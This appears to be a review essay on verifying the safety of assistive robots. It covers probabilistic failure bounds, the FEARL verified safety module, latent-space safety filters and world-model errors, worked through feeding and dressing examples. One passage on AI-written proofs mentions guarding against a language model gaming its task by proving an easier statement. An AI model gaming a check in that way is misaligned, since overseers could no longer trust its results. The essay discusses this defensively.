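The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. The same method showed that a simulated model racing car failed in at most 6.9% of runs with four right turns but up to 33.8% with four left turns. Its designers would then know where to improve it. Watson and colleagues advise caution about the absolute figures because their models are so simplified.

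### When multiplying probabilities misleads

The pooled table also has a subtler fault. Using it amounts to choosing the lighting anew at every step, but in reality darkness persists from one step to the next, so errors come in runs.

Suppose the feeding arm reaches the user's face only if the camera badly overestimates the distance in ten images in a row. The camera does this in 1% of images at bright meals and 60% at dark ones, and one meal in ten is dark. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.069. If errors were independent, the probability of ten in a row would be 0.069¹⁰, or about 1 in 400 billion. But at a dark meal the probability is 0.6¹⁰, about 0.006, so over all meals it is about 0.0006, or 1 in 1,650.

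Even that figure may be too low, because it assumes that errors on the ten images at a dark meal are independent, and the same scarf or shadow could spoil all of them. Watson and colleagues' separate tables have the same weakness, because the model draws the error at each step independently within a lighting condition.

Multiplying failure rates can also overstate how much a backup sensor helps. If each of two cameras fails at 1% of meals, multiplying the rates gives a joint failure at 1 meal in 10,000. But if all of these failures happen because low evening sun blinds both cameras at once, they fail together at 1 meal in 100, and the second camera adds no protection.

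Multiplication is valid when the second probability already takes account of what happened first. Watson and colleagues use it for successive periods of driving. If the first period fails with probability at most ε, and the second fails with probability at most ε′ from every situation in which the first can end, then the probability of a failure in either is at most

1 − (1 − ε)(1 − ε′)

The phrase "from every situation in which the first can end" is the composition rule applied to periods of time. If the risk is at most 1% in each bright period, it is at most 9.6% over ten bright periods. If the periods can be bright or dark in any order, the bound is 30.6% per period and 67% over three periods.

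### Combining proofs with tests

Vin and colleagues' tool, ScenicProver, lets engineers prove some contracts, test others in simulation, and assume the rest on stated grounds such as a manufacturer's specification. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, the tool takes the probability that both hold to be at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1

Adding the parts' failure probabilities gives an upper bound on the chance that at least one part fails, however the failures are related. If two parts each work 99% of the time, both work at least 98% of the time, slightly below the 98.01% found by multiplying their success rates, which assumes independent failures. This gap grows with the number of parts, and for twenty parts at 95% each, the lower bound on all of them working is zero.

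One of the two case studies is a simulated car that must brake before it gets too close to the car ahead. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the middle reading. The manufacturers guarantee the radar when the car ahead is wide enough and the laser when the air is clear, but they don't guarantee the camera. If the radar reads 20.3 metres, the laser 19.8 and the camera 5, the middle reading is 19.8. Whatever the camera reads, the middle reading lies between the radar and laser readings or equals one of them, so it is accurate whenever both of those are.

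This small proof covered 35% of the simulated situations, so the researchers could spend all their simulation time on the other 65%. After eight hours, they could guarantee that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%, compared with 91.55% without the sensor guarantees. The combined method produced a stronger guarantee in 15 minutes than the ordinary method in eight hours.

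The other case study is a simulated drone that flies along a wall in wind. Sensor guarantees and proofs covered 53% of the situations, and the final bound was 99.81% instead of 99.61%. The drone's contract also includes a liveness condition, which requires the drone to approach the wall or floor whenever it is too far away.

These bounds describe the simulated systems, and Vin and colleagues left the difference between simulation and reality to future work. They also assumed the sensor guarantees and the brakes' performance instead of measuring them. Even the drone's bound allows almost 2 failures in 1,000 flights, which would be far too many for a robot bringing a fork to someone's face. Running more simulations could tighten the bound but wouldn't correct a wrong assumption about the sensors.

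### Checking an old guarantee in a new place

An error table from one kitchen may not apply in another. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, replace each measured error rate with a range that allows for limited data, and calculate the lowest success rate consistent with all the ranges. They then collect new data in the place where the robot will work and estimate how likely the new error rates are to fall inside the old ranges.

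The researchers tested this on a simulated agent that has to reach a target without hitting a barrier. In familiar conditions the agent always succeeded, while the calculation guaranteed a success rate of only 58%. The probability that the old ranges still applied was 0.65 to 0.78. In ten other tests, the researchers added a constant offset to the agent's position estimates. Its success rate fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%, and the probability that the old ranges still applied was 0 in every test.

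The method separated these cases perfectly, but the researchers left out smaller offsets because they could not establish whether the old guarantee still covered them. A home robot would probably meet many such borderline changes. The reported probabilities are also medians over all the agent's possible positions, so they can look acceptable even when the ranges are wrong in one dark corner of the kitchen, where the user may eat.

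### A small readable decision-maker

Michael Fisher, a specialist in formal verification, proposes keeping the important decisions out of the learned parts. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, by Fisher, Collins and colleagues, describes a robot whose high-level choices all come from a rational agent, a program in which each decision has an explicit reason. The agent stores facts, called beliefs, and applies written rules to them. Learned vision and motor control stay in separate modules below the agent.

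For the feeding arm, the agent might store three yes-or-no beliefs: there is food on the fork, the mouth is open, and the user is facing the fork. With four actions (wait, approach, hold and retreat), this gives only 8 × 4 = 32 combinations of beliefs and action. A model checker can examine every sequence of these combinations and prove, for example, that the arm never starts an approach while the mouth is stored as closed. After an accident, an investigator could tell whether a rule was wrong or a belief was false.

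In the interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher tells Muehlhauser that such rules stay fairly readable as their number grows but that the proofs scale poorly. The agent should therefore be as small as possible. In this design, the lower modules do the planning, and the agent chooses among their plans.

Much of the danger in an assistive robot lies in those lower modules. The model checker's proof covers how the agent acts on its belief that the mouth is open, but not whether that belief is true. If the vision network classifies a grimace as an open mouth, the agent will correctly follow its rules and send the fork forward. The feeding arm's guarantee lost 6 cm, all of it because of the camera and the user's head, and no rule about when to approach would have recovered that distance.

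Fisher and colleagues partly address this with a "self model", a description of how each module should behave. If a sensor should report 20 times a second and reports only 10, the agent can treat it as faulty. They acknowledge that wrong readings at the right rate are often harder to detect, and that nobody can verify the people in the system. A readable agent is still worth having, because it removes one source of error with little effort and makes the remaining ones easier to trace.

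### Proofs written by AI

The conventional software in a robot, such as the agent's rules, the middle-value filter and the torque limit, is becoming much easier to verify. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Such work used to take experts years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 test programs, run on a modelled computer, finish without a crash or a memory error for all inputs under 64 megabytes.

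Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a language model's mistakes do little harm here because a small, separate checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model tries again. Vin and colleagues took a long time to write the proofs for the braking car by hand, while Claude Code wrote those for the similarly complex drone in a few minutes. ScenicProver generated the statements to be proved directly from the contracts, so the model could not make its task easier by proving something else.

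A feeding arm's software could pass every such check and still rely on an assumed head speed of 10 cm/s for a user whose spasms reach 50 cm/s. If proofs are quick to produce, engineers can practically verify the software again after every update and have more time to measure the camera's errors and the user's movements.

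## Can a small verified module make a large learned model safe?

Fisher's design put a small readable program above the learned parts of a robot. Engineers can also put a small verified network below them, between the large model and the motors. No verifier can check how the large model interprets the camera image and the spoken instruction, but every movement command comes from the small network.

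In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) describe FEARL, a system of this kind that they built and tested on robots that drive or walk to a target. None of these robots assisted a person, so any conclusions about robots that feed or dress people are inferences.

### A small network after a large one

FEARL divides the policy into a controller C and a safety module S:

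z = tanh(C(image, instruction)), action = S(s, z)

The controller can be a vision-language-action model (VLA). It outputs a context vector z of 12 to 128 numbers, and tanh maps each to a value between −1 and 1. The safety module receives z and simple sensor readings s, such as distances or the robot's position, and chooses the action. It has two layers of 32 units. In one version, the controller is built on a model with 256 million parameters, while the safety module has about 2,000, less than a sixth as many as an ACAS Xu network.

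The indoor tests used Stretch, a wheeled robot with an arm. Its sensor readings are 11 distances from a laser scanner, spread over the half-circle in front of it and capped at 3 metres. At each step the robot turns left, turns right or drives forward by about 6 cm. Five rules forbid some of these actions near obstacles. For example, if the three middle distances are all below 20 cm, the robot must not drive forward. In general form, a rule is

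s in R ⇒ S(s, z) not in U, for every z between −1 and 1

where R is a set of sensor readings and U the set of actions forbidden there.

### Why the context needs no meaning

The rule must hold for every z because nobody can verify the controller. The controller might misinterpret the picture, or a hostile instruction might trick it, so engineers cannot rule out any value of z.

Suppose the feeding arm's context is a single number, and its safety module sets the approach speed to

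v = (1 + z)(d − 5)

when the distance d is 5 cm or more. The speed is highest at z = 1, where it equals 2(d − 5), the limit from the earlier proof. The fork therefore obeys the limit for any z. The number might represent the user's appetite, the type of food or nothing that anyone could name, and the proof would be the same.

Now suppose the module computes v = d − 5 + z instead. If z were negative at every test meal, the arm would pass every test. But at d = 5, a z of 1 would send the fork towards the mouth at 1 cm per second. Trying to prove the module safe for every z would expose this fault before it occurred at a meal.

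The safety module's contract has only one assumption, that each context number lies between −1 and 1. The tanh function guarantees this no matter how the controller was trained, so engineers can replace the controller without repeating the proof.

The same independence limits what the rules can express. They cannot depend on information that only the controller has, because z has no agreed meaning. The proof also covers safety but not liveness, since the fork never moves if z stays at −1.

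### Certifying a region by sampling

A trained network usually breaks its rules on some inputs. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 networks for a simple navigation task and examined the five best. None of the five collided in 100 trials, yet an exact verifier found unsafe inputs for all of them. Engineers can't decide what to do next from a verdict of "unsafe" alone, so they need to know which inputs are safe.

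Finding all the safe inputs exactly is even harder than finding one counterexample. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, estimate them with a method called ε-ProVe:

1. Start with a box that contains every allowed input.
2. Run the network on n random points in the box.
3. If it obeys the rules at every point, mark the box safe. If it breaks them at every point, mark the box unsafe.
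4. Otherwise, cut the box in half and repeat the test on each half, up to a set number of cuts.

The reasoning is the same as for a run of meals without a failure. If more than a share ρ of a box were unsafe, all n points would pass with a probability below (1 − ρ)ⁿ. The confidence in one box is therefore

1 − (1 − ρ)ⁿ

FEARL's simulations used ρ = 0.5% and n = 3,500, which leaves about a 1 in 40 million chance of error for each box. These chances add up over many boxes, and the overall confidence target was 99.99%.

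"Certified" here means that a region is very probably at least 99.5% safe. That is weaker than the verifiers' "verified", which allows no exceptions. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) found that 0.02% to 0.5% of the volume that ε-ProVe accepted was wrong, which is within its tolerance. On the hardest task, a sound method, which accepts no wrong inputs, found 79% of the correct region, while ε-ProVe found 85% before it ran into memory problems.

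After sampling, the 2024 study checked every accepted region in its navigation task again with the exact verifier Marabou, which took about two hours per network. The FEARL paper describes no such second check, although its safety modules are small enough that one looks feasible.

### Results in simulation

FEARL adds a safety filter for inputs outside the certified region. If the proposed action for such an input breaks a rule, the filter replaces it with a permitted one. Inside the region, the safety module's action goes straight to the motors.

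| Task | Certified volume | Computing time | Success, without → with filter | Violations, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot in a flat arena | 99.4% | 23 seconds | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Indoor robot, labelled context | 78.9% | 25 minutes | 73.1% → 71.3% | 1.3% → 0% |
| Indoor robot, VLA | 91.2% | 45 minutes | 80.1% → 68.2% | 2.7% → 0% |
| Outdoor four-legged robot | 82.7% | 55 minutes | 89.6% → 87.2% | 1.6% → 0% |

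The filter removed every violation in these runs, with little loss of success in three of the four rows. The VLA's success rate fell by 12 percentage points, even though the filter replaced only 1.13% of its actions. Collisions cannot explain that drop, because runs that ended in a collision already counted as failures, and only 2.7% of runs had ended that way without the filter. Most of the lost runs would therefore have reached the target without touching anything. The filter may have pushed the robot into situations from which the VLA could not recover, but the paper does not investigate the cause.

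### Eighteen trips with a real robot

Corsi and colleagues then ran a variant of the indoor policy on a real Stretch, without retraining, in a space of about 2.5 by 1.8 metres. In 18 episodes with the filter, the robot never collided. Without the filter, it collided in 27.8% of episodes, which matches 5 out of 18. It reached its target in 61.1% of episodes both with and without the filter.

The filter very likely helped. If it had made no difference, all five collisions would have fallen in the unfiltered half only about 2% of the time. But 18 episodes without a collision are too few to show how rare collisions are with the filter. By the same calculation as for the feeding arm's meals, (1 − p)¹⁸ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.15, so the collision rate with the filter could be as high as about 15% per episode at 95% confidence.

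With the filter and without it, 11 of 18 trips succeeded. If a collision ended the episode, as it did in simulation, then 5 of the 7 failures without the filter were collisions. None of the 7 failures with the filter involved a collision. The filter apparently turned crashes into unfinished trips, which is a better outcome for a robot on wheels.

The certificate for the real robot was much weaker than those in simulation. To save time, the researchers tested only 100 points per box, and they reported 97.6% confidence at a tolerance of ρ = 0.5%. By ε-ProVe's formula, 100 points give a confidence of only 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%, for a single box. Reaching 97.6% would take about 750 points, or a tolerance of 3.7%. Unless the extended version of ε-ProVe used in FEARL raises the confidence in some other way, the published figure is too high.

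### A bound that excludes nothing

FEARL's main theorem limits how often the filtered robot breaks a rule:

violation rate ≤ ρ × D × V

V is the certified share of the input volume. D is the maximum visit density, the ratio of how often the robot meets its most frequent inputs to how often it would meet them if it met all inputs equally often. For the indoor robot, ρ = 0.005 and V = 0.789, so the bound is 0.0039 × D.

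D is at least 1, so even in the best case the theorem allows violations in 0.4% of steps, or about two in a run of 500 steps. Once D exceeds about 253, the bound passes 100% and no longer limits violations. D for a real robot is easily larger than that. If each of the 11 distances stayed within one half of its range, the robot would use only 1/2¹¹ of the sensor space, and D would be at least 2,048.

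The paper also bounds how much the filter can reduce performance, and this bound is even looser. For the VLA version, it is at least 500 × 0.088 = 44 times the highest possible score for a run, so the measured drop of 12 points is the only useful guide to the loss.

Certified volume is a poor measure of safety because most of the input volume is safe by definition. The five rules together apply to about 1% of it, and no action is forbidden elsewhere. Since 20 cm is a fifteenth of the 3-metre range, the three middle distances are all below 20 cm in only (1/15)³, or 0.03%, of the input volume. A network could in principle drive forward in every such case and still stay within the 0.5% tolerance. The trained networks evidently did not behave like this, since they rarely collided even without the filter, but the percentage would be more informative if it covered only inputs to which some rule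 applies.

For rules this simple, engineers could also leave the filter on all the time. Comparing 11 distances with 20 cm takes almost no computing, and the robot would then obey the rules at every step where a permitted action existed, with no need for a statistical certificate. The case for certifying regions is stronger when the filter is slow. In the 2024 study, a filter with 1,000 logical formulas made the simple navigation task 31 to 40 times slower, and restricting the filter to uncertified regions reduced the slowdown to 13 to 22 times. A feeding arm with seven joints and continuously variable speeds might need a filter that slow, but FEARL's experiments covered only three or four fixed commands. With certification, engineers also know before deployment where the robot can run without its filter.

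### Safe actions and unsafe movements

Each FEARL rule forbids an action in the current step, and none refers to what happens afterwards. The indoor robot, for example, may not turn left or drive forward when obstacles are close on its left, and may not turn right or drive forward when they are close on its right. A series of permitted steps can therefore lead it into a passage that is tight on both sides, where all three actions are forbidden and it has no command to stop or reverse.

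*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) defines a safe dead end as a move that passes the safety check for the current step but leaves the policy no chance of finishing the task safely. In one simulated search for an apple, the original policy failed with a safety cost of 23. A method that judged only the next movement gave up early with a cost of 3. The paper's method, which also estimates what each option leaves possible, reached the apple with a cost of 11. Across six simulated settings, it lowered the average safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5% and kept the success rate within 2.5 percentage points of the original policy's. However, it does not guarantee that the executed action is safe.

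A wheeled robot in a dead end can usually wait for help, but a dressing robot that freezes with a sweater halfway over someone's head can satisfy every rule against moving too fast and still endanger the person. The feeding arm's invariant avoids this kind of gap for distance because its proof covers every later step. That proof depends on a model of the arm's motion, whereas FEARL's proof about the safety module uses no such model.

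It is easier to test whether a robot follows rules about whole movements than to prove that it will. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) expresses rules such as "turn smoothly" in a formal language for signals over time, then scores recordings of a robot against them without examining its network. The worst score shows how badly the robot broke a rule and can guide retraining, but it covers only the recorded runs.

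### Trusting the distance readings

The guarantee also assumes accurate sensor readings. On the real Stretch, if the scanner received no valid reflection in some direction, the software recorded 3 metres of free space. A glass door that returned no signal would therefore count as open floor, and both the safety module and the filter would let the robot drive into it. Recording zero instead would be safer but might stop the robot often.

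The rules can miss thin objects even when the scanner works. The 11 directions are 18 degrees apart, so at 20 cm neighbouring beams are about 6 cm apart. A chair leg 3 cm wide can intercept at most one beam, but every rule requires short distances on two or three neighbouring beams.

Keeping the safety readings separate from the rest of the system can keep them working when another part fails. In one trial, the robot lost its way after the tracking system gave it a wrong position, but it kept avoiding obstacles because the laser scanner did not depend on the tracker.

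A feeding arm would lose part of this advantage, because it usually estimates its distance to the mouth using a camera and another large network. A simple proximity sensor on the fork would need neither, but it could not distinguish lips from the rim of a bowl. A rule to keep away from every surface would prevent the arm from picking up food.

### Hot soup, a fragile wrist and a refusal

Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that their rules cannot cover dangers that depend on what an object is, such as a glass placed near the edge of a table. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) gives another example, a container of liquid passing close to electronics. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a filter that enforces physical limits cannot infer that handing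 someone a knife is dangerous. Assistive robots face many such cases.

Serving hot soup safely mainly requires another sensor. A small thermometer near the spoon would give the safety module one more input, and a rule could forbid the robot from bringing the spoon to the mouth when the reading is above a chosen temperature. This would hardly make verification harder, but the engineers would still have to confirm that the thermometer measures the soup and not the cooler spoon.

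A fragile wrist needs a limit that suits the person. A dressing robot could measure the force F with which it pulls on a sleeve, and a clinician could enter the user's own limit, F_max. If the safety module received both numbers, engineers could prove once that

F ≥ F_max ⇒ the robot does not pull harder

for every F_max in a stated range, and the same proof would serve every user. This is a possible extension that nobody has tested in FEARL. It would also leave a gap, because a sensor in the gripper measures the total pull on the cloth. If the sleeve catches on a thumb, a pull that is safe for the arm as a whole may be too much for the wrist.

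Feeding arms already have simple force limits. The arm in *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* stopped when the force exceeded 3 newtons, and participants had an emergency button. *Design of a Breakaway Utensil Attachment for Enhanced Safety in Robot-Assisted Feeding* (Chang, Yow and colleagues, 2025) added a purely mechanical backup, a utensil mount that breaks at about 65 newtons. A safety module could read the force and the button directly, and the mount would still work if the module failed.

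Refusal is the hardest of these cases. Participants in *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026) often wanted a robot to ask before it moved. A rule that forbids movement until the user has pressed "yes" needs only one extra input. But some users cannot press a button, and people also refuse by closing their mouths, turning away or falling silent.

Recognising those signs requires a learned model. *WAFFLE* (2025) describes one that uses wearable sensors to predict when someone is ready for a bite, then converts the prediction to "proceed" or "stop" using a threshold the user chooses. The tests included two people with motor impairments. Like the rules in Fisher's agent, a safety module that acts on this signal is only as reliable as the prediction.

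People can also disagree about the rule itself. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), everyone agreed that a resident's refusal of therapy must be respected in the end, but all groups except the residents wanted the robot to encourage the resident first. Engineers would have to decide how often a robot may ask again before they could prove that it follows the rule. A robot offering a spoonful of food may need to accept the first refusal.

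### Verifying a module or reading the whole model

Developers can also try to make the large model itself safer. *ShieldVLA* (2026) reports training that lowered the safety cost by 57% on average and raised success rates compared with an earlier method. Such training can cover dangers that no simple sensor can detect, but it does not prove that the model will act safely in an unfamiliar situation. Kim and colleagues argue that when safety is built only into the model, nothing stops a bad decision from reaching the motors. They propose separate modules for physical limits, the meaning of a situation and people's expectations, but theirs is a position paper and does not test this design.

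Making the large model readable also helps engineers find the cause of a mistake. If the home robot goes to the wrong target, a verified safety module can keep it from hitting the furniture on the way but doesn't reveal why it went there. In the labelled version of FEARL's indoor system, the 12 context numbers are the chosen target, the positions of all three targets, and the robot's own position and direction, so an engineer could see at once whether the controller had misinterpreted the instruction or misjudged the target's position. The indoor VLA version passes on 16 unlabelled numbers, so finding the same error would require probes and interventions.

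With the filter on, the labelled version succeeded 71.3% of the time and the other version 68.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. These results show no sign that readable context made the robot worse, but the two controllers differ in too many ways for a fair comparison. The rules had to hold for every context vector in both versions, so the labels did not affect them.

For distance, force and temperature, the small module is the better use of effort, because engineers can state the rule in units and check it without understanding the large model. This doesn't hold for a rule such as "do not continue if the user has refused". The safety module needs the refusal as a number with a fixed meaning, and if only the large model can detect it, someone has to establish that the number is right. *From Words to Safety* (2025) describes a navigation system with this dependence. One module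 turns a user's spoken or written instruction into a formal constraint, another locates the objects it mentions, and a filter then enforces the constraint. If the second module mistakes the cat's bed for a cushion the user mentioned, the filter will enforce the constraint in the wrong place.

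## Can safety be judged inside a learned latent space?

FEARL could state its rules in centimetres because a laser scanner measures distance. Nobody has a comparable formula for spilled soup, a sleeve caught on a thumb or a face tightening in discomfort, although a carer could recognise them in a photograph. Researchers therefore have people label whether images show a failure, and train a network to predict the labels from a world model's latent vector. A latent safety filter uses that network to check where each proposed action would lead, and replaces actions that would end in failure.

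The main tests used a walking humanoid, simulated cars, and robot arms that handled food and wax. None of these robots was assisting a person.

### From a camera image to a safe action

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design. A world model encodes the camera image as a latent vector z and predicts the next vector, f(z, a), for any action a. A classifier l(z) outputs a positive number for acceptable situations and a negative one for failures.

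The classifier covers only the present moment, and a spoon can be beyond saving before any soup has left it. The filter therefore needs a second number, V(z), which is the lowest l the robot will meet if it acts as safely as possible from now on:

V(z) = min{ l(z), max over a of V(f(z, a)) }

This is a learned counterpart of the reachability calculations for known equations. If V is negative, no action can prevent a failure.

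Suppose the feeding arm carries soup on a spoon. There are four possible states and two actions, "advance" and "level out".

| State | l | "Advance" leads to | "Level out" leads to | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 3 | Tilted | Level | 3 |
| Tilted | 1 | Tipping | Level | 1 |
| Tipping | 0.5 | Spilled | Spilled | −1 |
| Spilled | −1 | Spilled | Spilled | −1 |

V is easiest to compute backwards from the spill, where it is −1 because soup doesn't return to the spoon. From "tipping", both actions end in a spill, so V = min{0.5, −1} = −1, even though the classifier rates the picture as acceptable. A level spoon can stay level forever, so its V is 3. From "tilted", levelling the spoon leads to a state with a V of 3 and advancing leads to one with a V of −1, so V = min{1, 3} = 1. If the policy selects "advance" from "tilted", the filter computes a V of −1 for the next state and levels the spoon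 instead.

The equation alone does not settle these values. Setting V to −1 in all four states would also satisfy it, because the value of "level" depends on itself. Researchers therefore train with a slightly different version, which has only one solution:

V(z) = (1 − γ) l(z) + γ min{ l(z), max over a of V(f(z, a)) }

where γ is just below 1. A real latent space has far too many states for a table, so a reinforcement-learning program estimates V and the safest action by trial and error inside the world model. Both can be wrong.

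### Chocolates, sweets and a humanoid

AnySafe lets the user specify a failure at runtime by supplying a picture of it. The filter then treats any latent vector too similar to the picture's as a failure. For example, a user might give a dressing robot a picture of a sleeve bunched at the elbow. The method assumes that the world model's training data included such images.

Agrawal and colleagues first tested their safety filter on a simulated car, from 250 starting points where it was possible to avoid a forbidden region. The filter kept the car out in 92.4% of runs, compared with 90.8% for a filter trained on one fixed region and 98.8% for one that received the car's true position. They then had a real robot arm replay 30 recorded sweeps that pushed chocolates towards a forbidden part of a table. With the filter on, the chocolates came closer than the permitted distance less than 2% of the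 time.

A safety filter that switches abruptly to the safest action can prevent the robot from completing its task. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm pick up an open bag of sweets, with 60 trials per method.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted without spilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
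| Latent barrier function | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Overall, the switching filter replaced spills with stalls and completed no more lifts than the unfiltered policy. The barrier version allows any action that satisfies, apart from a small safety margin,

V(f(z, a)) ≥ α V(z)

With α = 0.9, one step may lower the current safety value by at most a tenth. The filter picks the action within this limit that is closest to the policy's proposal, so the arm can slide the bag to a better position instead of freezing.

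This works only if V falls gradually as a spill approaches. An ordinary classifier jumps from "acceptable" to "failure", so nearly all actions look equally good until just before the spill. Nakamura and colleagues therefore penalised steep changes during training. Without that penalty, the barrier version also completed only 38% of lifts.

There were no spills in 60 trials, but the 95% upper bound on the spill rate is still about 5%, and the trials used only three starting arrangements. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their learned components rule out a formal guarantee.

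*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (Li, 2026) applied a switching filter to a Unitree G1 humanoid. The filter changes only the forward, sideways and turning speeds, and the robot's existing controller moves the joints. With both a camera and a laser scanner, the robot reached its goal more often, collided less and stayed further from obstacles than with either sensor alone. On the real robot, the obstacle was a bin with a radius of about 25 cm. Engineers could write a distance rule for a bin, so this test supports using several sensors more than judging safety from images.

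### A free sleeve and a snagged one

Suppose a dressing robot's camera cannot capture the user's hand inside a sleeve. In one physical state the sleeve is free, and in another it has caught on the thumb. If the encoder E gives both states the same latent vector, then any filter r that uses only this vector and the action must treat them alike:

E(free) = E(snagged), so r(E(free), pull) = r(E(snagged), pull)

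Suppose the sleeve is free in 990 of 1,000 such moments and snagged in the other 10. Always allowing the pull would permit all 10 harmful pulls, while always refusing it would block all 990 harmless ones. Choosing at random with equal probability would allow about 5 harmful pulls and refuse about 495 harmless ones. A better classifier, a stricter threshold or an extra alarm would not help if it used the same vector, so no filter based on that vector can be both safe and permissive here.

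Earlier latent vectors might help if the cloth moved differently as it caught, but two runs with different outcomes can also have identical latent histories. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) give an example in *Latent Safety Filters*. A simulated cart balances a pole on a four-metre track, and the encoder keeps only the pole's angle and rotation speed. The cart starts at rest in the middle in the first run, and 1.5 metres off-centre and moving outwards in the second. The latent vectors match at every moment and the world model predicts them perfectly, yet the cart leaves the track after 9.0 seconds in the first run and 1.8 seconds in the second.

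Such losses are sometimes tolerable. Mootz and colleagues compare a latent safety estimate φ(z) with the true safety margin h. If φ is no higher than the true margin in one chosen reference state for each z, then

h ≥ φ(z) − D(z)

where D(z) is the furthest that true safety can fall below the reference among reachable states with the same z. If sleeves that look alike differ in tension by at most 2 newtons, a filter can keep 2 newtons in reserve. If the hidden tension can grow without limit, no reserve is large enough. The filter needs a second reserve for the world model's prediction errors.

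To estimate both reserves, the researchers trained 30 ordinary encoders for the cart and 30 from which the cart's position also had to be recoverable. That requirement ties the latent space to a measured quantity, as physically interpretable world models do. It cut the median D from 0.80 to 0.03, on a scale where the centre of the track scores 1 and its ends score 0. The two reserves used up the entire safe range with all 30 ordinary encoders, but left some of it with 29 of the 30 others. Prediction error did not show which encoders were better, and was slightly higher on average for the better group. A developer who checks only how well a world model predicts could therefore miss the problem.

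### Wax that looks cool

Sometimes a latent space lacks safety information because the image never contained it. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate, and a filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials with both an infrared and an ordinary camera, but left it on the hotplate in 17 of 20 with the ordinary camera alone.

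When Kim and colleagues gave safe and unsafe moments equal weight, a probe on the ordinary camera's latent vector had an accuracy of 63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Its unweighted accuracy was 87%, but that figure is misleading because most moments were safe.

They then trained a world model to predict infrared images from ordinary ones, and removed the infrared camera for the test. The arm lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but at widely varying temperatures and often too early. The extra training taught the robot how to respond to hot wax, but the ordinary images still did not show the temperature.

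### When the world model is wrong

The prediction can fail even if the latent vector describes the present well. In a second test, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. A camera can show spilled rice but not whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that then caused one. With a touch sensor on the gripper, the model made this mistake once.

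The world may also behave differently from the training data. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car that moved 1.5 times as fast as usual in a slippery area. Disagreement among several networks that predict the same thing, a common warning signal, stayed low because the networks had all trained without the slippery area and made similar mistakes. ACoFi, a method from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026), checks each safety value against an updated one after the next image arrives. Its signal stayed at zero for several steps after the car sped up because both values came from training in the same faulty world model.

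Cao and Bansal instead compare the predicted latent vector ẑ with the vector z that the encoder computes from the next image. Recent differences set a radius q, and the filter uses the lowest value within that distance of the next prediction:

V̄ = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q

In the soup example, suppose the model predicts "tilted", which has a value of 1. If recent errors have been large enough to put "tipping" within the radius, V̄ is −1 and the filter levels the spoon.

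The researchers made 480 runs with a real robot arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images were two-thirds of a second old, their filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best competing filter. In a simulated task with a vase, a filter based on disagreement caused the fewest failures when the researchers disturbed the model's timing, but it often kept the arm from finishing.

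Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive, since q grows only after the model has made errors. The method also depends on the encoder. In the cart example, prediction and observation agree perfectly, so q would shrink while the cart ran off the track.

### Counting the safe actions a filter must refuse

A filter that prevents failures may still refuse many safe actions. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure how far a latent space forces a filter to do this. They group similar combinations of latent vector and action into cells, and define the overlap as the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell can refuse an unsafe action only by refusing its whole cell, so to refuse every recorded unsafe action it must also refuse at least this share of the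 safe ones.

The researchers compared three filter designs in a simulated maze, where a ball had to avoid walls and a block that only the camera could detect. They set each filter to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

| Design | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions involving the block accepted | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier added to an unchanged world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
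| Safety labels added to the world model's training | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The filters blocked fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests because their outputs can vary within a cell. Without any filter, the ball also reached 72% of reachable goals, but 48% of all runs ended in a collision, compared with 7% with the separate encoder.

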